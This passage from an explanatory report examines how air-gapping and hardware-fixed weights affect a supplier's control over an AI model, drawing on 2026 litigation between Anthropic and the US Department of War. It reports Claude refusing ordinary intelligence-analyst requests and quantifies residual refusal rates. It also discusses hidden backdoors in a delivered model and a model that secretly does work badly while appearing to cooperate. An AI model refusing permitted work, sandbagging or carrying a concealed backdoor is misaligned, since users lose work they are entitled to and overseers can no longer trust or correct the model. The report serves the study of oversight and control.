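If two devices disagree, the owner can't tell which is wrong, so they may need a third device and a majority vote, as in the Triconex controllers. The devices still need separate origins, because different brands may contain the same purchased block of circuit design or memory from the same factory. The part that compares the answers also has to be trustworthy, though it can be simple enough to inspect closely. Comparing answers won't reveal a Trojan that leaks secrets while giving correct answers.

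The owner of a chip with the model's weights in its wiring can compare it with an ordinary software copy of the model. Running 10,000 images through both would probably expose an altered wire, since a changed weight affects the scores for many images, but it would miss a circuit that stays inactive until triggered.

### Faults that nobody can patch

Read-only code also makes the manufacturer's honest mistakes permanent. In 2018, the researcher Kate Temkin disclosed a flaw in the read-only boot code of NVIDIA's Tegra X1. The chip is used in Nintendo's Switch games console and in the Jetson TX1, a small computer for robots and drones. Anyone with physical access to an affected device could run their own code before secure boot had checked anything. NVIDIA could correct new chips in the factory, but no update could repair the ones already sold.

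If the boot code has such a fault, signatures on the operating system and the model are no longer strong evidence that either is unaltered. A fault in the inference program or the weights weakens the other protections less, but if these are also in read-only memory, the owner still has to replace a part to fix it.

Replacing a faulty chip can be slow. The spares probably have the same fault, so the owner must wait for the maker to correct the design and produce new ones. Hardware Trojans cause a similar problem. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* notes that finding one late in the supply chain means discarding the entire batch.

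Designers can reduce the risk by keeping the read-only code very short, so that experts can check every line before production. Some chips also have spare fuses that can replace faulty instructions with corrected ones, but there is room for only a handful of corrections. The maker normally locks this feature before delivery because an attacker could misuse it.

An owner can sometimes keep using a faulty device by blocking access to the fault. Exploiting the Tegra flaw required physical access, so a water company could disable the port and lock its detector in a cabinet. Those steps would not be enough for a drone that an enemy might capture.

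## Does isolation end the supplier's control over the model?

A supplier can influence how a model behaves without sabotaging it, by choosing the training data, deciding what the model should refuse to do, and building the next version. An air gap cuts the supplier's connection to the finished model, but the results of those choices are already in the weights.

Two lawsuits in 2026 between Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and the US Department of War tested how much control a supplier keeps over its model. They are useful evidence because each side had good reason to challenge the other's technical claims, and much of the record is public.

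### Two restrictions and an ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the terms of use eventually allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

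In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law didn't address the surveillance that AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department.

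On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since designating the company a supply-chain risk implies that it endangers national security, while forcing it to supply Claude implies that it is essential.

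Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged one designation in a federal court in California and the other in a federal appeals court in Washington.

### What Anthropic could reach after installation

The department's case initially depended on whether Anthropic could access its classified networks. In a four-page memo of 2 March, Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, which would have required a way into those networks. Anthropic answered with declarations from two executives, which the California court treated as undisputed.

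| Question | Answer in the court record |
|---|---|
| Can Anthropic see what the department's users type? | No |
| Can it change an installed model or switch it off? | No |
| Who approves a new version? | The department, after it and the cloud providers have tested it |
| Who monitors use? | A program gives each prompt a risk score, which Anthropic can't see. The program can't block a prompt or affect the model |
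| Can Anthropic enforce its two restrictions? | Only as terms of a contract |

Anthropic updates an installed Claude model by training a new model to replace it, rather than patching it like ordinary software. Testers then give the new model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with reference results and people's answers. Anthropic responds to their feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests.

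These facts come from Anthropic's employees, not from an independent inspection. But the department controlled what ran on its networks, so it was in a good position to contradict them. It offered no evidence against them and relied on one of the declarations to describe its own testing. It had also audited its Anthropic software for intrusions and didn't claim to have found any.

The department then dropped the claim. On 17 March Michael still considered it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. The government later wrote in a filing that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". On this evidence, the department had shut Anthropic out of the installed model. The court described what Anthropic could do but not how the department had wired its networks,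 so the case doesn't show whether a strict air gap or a well-run, filtered connection kept Anthropic out.

Michael's memo also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. That can't happen to a model whose weights stay the same, though it can still go out of date.

### What the supplier still decides

The department's remaining argument was that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude before delivery to reflect the company's own moral and policy judgments. An air gap would not prevent this, because the department would install the altered model itself. Its tests might also miss the change, for the same reason they might miss any deliberate backdoor.

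The argument is stronger without the secrecy. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes restrictions that Anthropic openly builds into Claude. Some are specific, such as refusing to help make biological or nuclear weapons. Others come from training Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of principles such as weighing helpfulness against possible harm. Nobody can list every request that will conflict with a general principle, so even an honest supplier can't tell a commander exactly what the model will refuse.

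Claude refused requests from government users more than once. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) lists requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. These are normal subjects for an intelligence analyst.

At least one of the incidents is poor evidence about Claude Gov. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to solve the problem, and nothing in the California record suggests that the CDC was dissatisfied. But the incident does support part of the department's argument, because the CDC needed the supplier's help to get a model that would do its work.

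Testing can make refusals rare without ruling them out. If the model refuses none of 3,000 realistic prompts, testers can be 95% confident that it refuses fewer than about one in 1,000. If 10,000 analysts each send 20 prompts a day, that rate still allows up to 200 refusals a day. A crisis could produce more, because people would ask about situations the testers hadn't imagined.

An analyst can see a refusal and turn to another model or do the work by hand. It would be worse if a model appeared to cooperate but deliberately did the job badly. The California court found no articulable reason to believe that Anthropic had done this or planned to.

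The supplier also decides what the next version contains and whether to offer it. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas of the Washington court argued at the May hearing that it hardly mattered whether the judges considered the current model or the one the department would need in three months, because AI would be "totally different" by then. The department can reject a new version, but then it has to keep an ageing model or switch to another supplier. Its order to remove Claude allowed up to 180 days.

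A contract can restrict a user even when the supplier has no technical control. According to Michael, Anthropic said at a negotiating meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. The installed model would have worked the same if a commander had ignored that rule, but a commander who obeyed it would have had to wait for an answer during an operation.

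Much of the department's argument applies to other suppliers. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". That is a fair description of a large language model, but the department conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other large language models. Anthropic differed from other suppliers because it had declared two restrictions and, in the department's view, could no longer be trusted.

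Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a system that missions depend on. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government, but critics of the designation accepted part of this argument. An early Lawfare article described serious legal problems with the government's actions but acknowledged that Claude raised concerns about the supplier's reliability.

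A promise to allow "all lawful uses" would not have removed this uncertainty, because signing a contract doesn't change the model's weights. A supplier that accepts all the department's terms may still deliver a model with refusals left over from its commercial training, and the department would have less warning of them than Anthropic gave it.

### Two statutes, two rulings

Both statutes let the department exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems, but they define a supply-chain risk differently.

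| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or subvert it in some other way | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful (27 August) | Designation lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |

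In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that section 3252 covers covert acts and hacks, not a company's open position on contract terms. She found nothing connecting Anthropic's public stubbornness with a risk of secret sabotage. The department had also broken its own rules, which required its intelligence under secretary to write a risk assessment. Michael had written it instead, and nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered a milder measure.

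Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it due process. She cited, among other evidence, an email of 4 March, the day after the designation, in which Michael told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. Her ruling left the department free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, which Rao joined. They took "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control, which doesn't imply bad intentions. In their view, Anthropic manipulates how Claude functions by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas as calling this a "certainty" rather than a risk, while accepting that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds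 the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered what a supplier does to a product's function, regardless of its reasons.

The difference in wording explains how one designation could be lawful and the other unlawful, but not why the courts also disagreed about the Constitution. The D.C. Circuit held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions, and had given it a fair chance to respond. Lin had reached the opposite conclusion on both points from largely the same events.

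Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could reach an installed model, and that the D.C. Circuit found it enough for designation that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply updates. Even a perfect air gap therefore doesn't protect a supplier from designation under section 4713.

Anthropic's victory in California did not bring Claude back, because the other designation remained in force. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported that the Washington court had refused in April to suspend it during the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that the judges weighed one company's financial loss against the prospect of a court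 managing how the department obtains AI during a war.

### The dissent and the petition

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" too far, according to PJ Media. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

The wording of section 4713 gives each side some support. "Otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious additions, and "otherwise" suggests manipulation of the same kind. But the list also includes extracting data, which doesn't have to be malicious.

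The majority's reading could cover most makers of commercial language models, because they train their models to refuse some requests and so, by this logic, manipulate their products too. But the statute requires the head of an agency to decide in writing that an exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. How much this protects a supplier depends on how closely courts examine the decision. Past practice offers little guidance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* found only one earlier public use of the law, against the software company Acronis AG in 2025.

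On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

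The government opposed the petition on 18 November, arguing mainly that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for this prediction. The court appears not to have decided by 4 December.

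### Access, updates and training

The case separates three kinds of control that a supplier can have, and isolation affects each one differently.

| Control | What the supplier can do | Effect of an air gap | Effect of weights fixed in hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Watch the installed model, change it or switch it off | Ends it | Prevents changes to the weights, but not watching or switching off |
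| Updates | Decide what later versions contain and whether to offer them | Lets the owner decide whether and when to install them | Rules them out, or requires a new part for each |
| Training | Decide what the model can do and what it refuses | None | Makes the supplier's choices permanent |

If the department had used a chip with the model fixed in hardware, Anthropic could not have changed the model through an update, but any refusals already trained into the weights would also have been permanent.

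Training is the hardest kind of control to take away from the supplier. The owner of the radar classifier can do so by training the model from scratch, but few organisations could train a leading language model that way. An owner who holds a language model's weights can train it further to remove refusals, if the contract allows this. The extra training may also change other behaviour, so the owner then has to repeat the tests.

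Smaller models involve similar choices, though these are often easier to see. Suppose the radar classifier's supplier decides that the classifier should never report a vehicle as a target if it might be an ambulance. The supplier could set a very high threshold for reporting such vehicles as targets, or train the model to favour "ambulance" in doubtful cases. The owner can read the threshold in the settings, but a preference learned in training shows up only in tests with doubtful images. Many armies would welcome the rule, but they would need to know about it before relying on the classifier.

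### What a supplier without access can't do

Shutting out the supplier also removes a safeguard. Anthropic can detect some harmful uses of the commercial version of Claude as they happen and sometimes intervene, but it can do neither on Claude Gov. If an official used Claude Gov to compile files on thousands of Americans, Anthropic would have no direct way of finding out. Anthropic's contract would prohibit this, but the department would have to detect violations by its own staff.

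A military operation worsened the dispute, and Anthropic couldn't check the prompts to see how Claude had been used in it. An Anthropic executive had asked another software supplier about that use, and the department took the question as a sign that Claude might not be available when needed. The California record contains no explanation of the executive's concern. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the use. RedState, citing press reports that Anthropic filed in court, identifies the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January.

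The department can do the monitoring itself because it keeps the risk scores, but someone has to review the high-scoring prompts. If the 10,000 analysts send 200,000 prompts a day, reviewing the riskiest 0.1% means checking 200 prompts, which takes ten hours a day at three minutes each. The reviewers also need enough independence to report a superior, which a supplier's staff would have had automatically.

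Isolation also makes faults harder to correct. Anthropic states in its declarations that government customers had only ever given it positive feedback about Claude's performance, apart from the dispute over restrictions. This is weak evidence that the model made few mistakes, because Anthropic sees only what customers choose to report. An analyst who gets a wrong answer about a secret operation may not be allowed to show Anthropic the prompt. Staff can write a similar unclassified prompt, but it may not reproduce the fault. Even after engineers find the cause, the corrected model has to go through the department's tests before anyone can use it.

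The water plant can use an outward data diode to send the detector's alarms and error logs to its supplier without giving the supplier any way to change the detector. If the supplier serves 50 plants, it may notice that the same pump model causes false alarms at several of them and warn the rest. An intelligence agency can't send out its analysts' prompts, so it has to employ people who can find the model's faults without the supplier's help.
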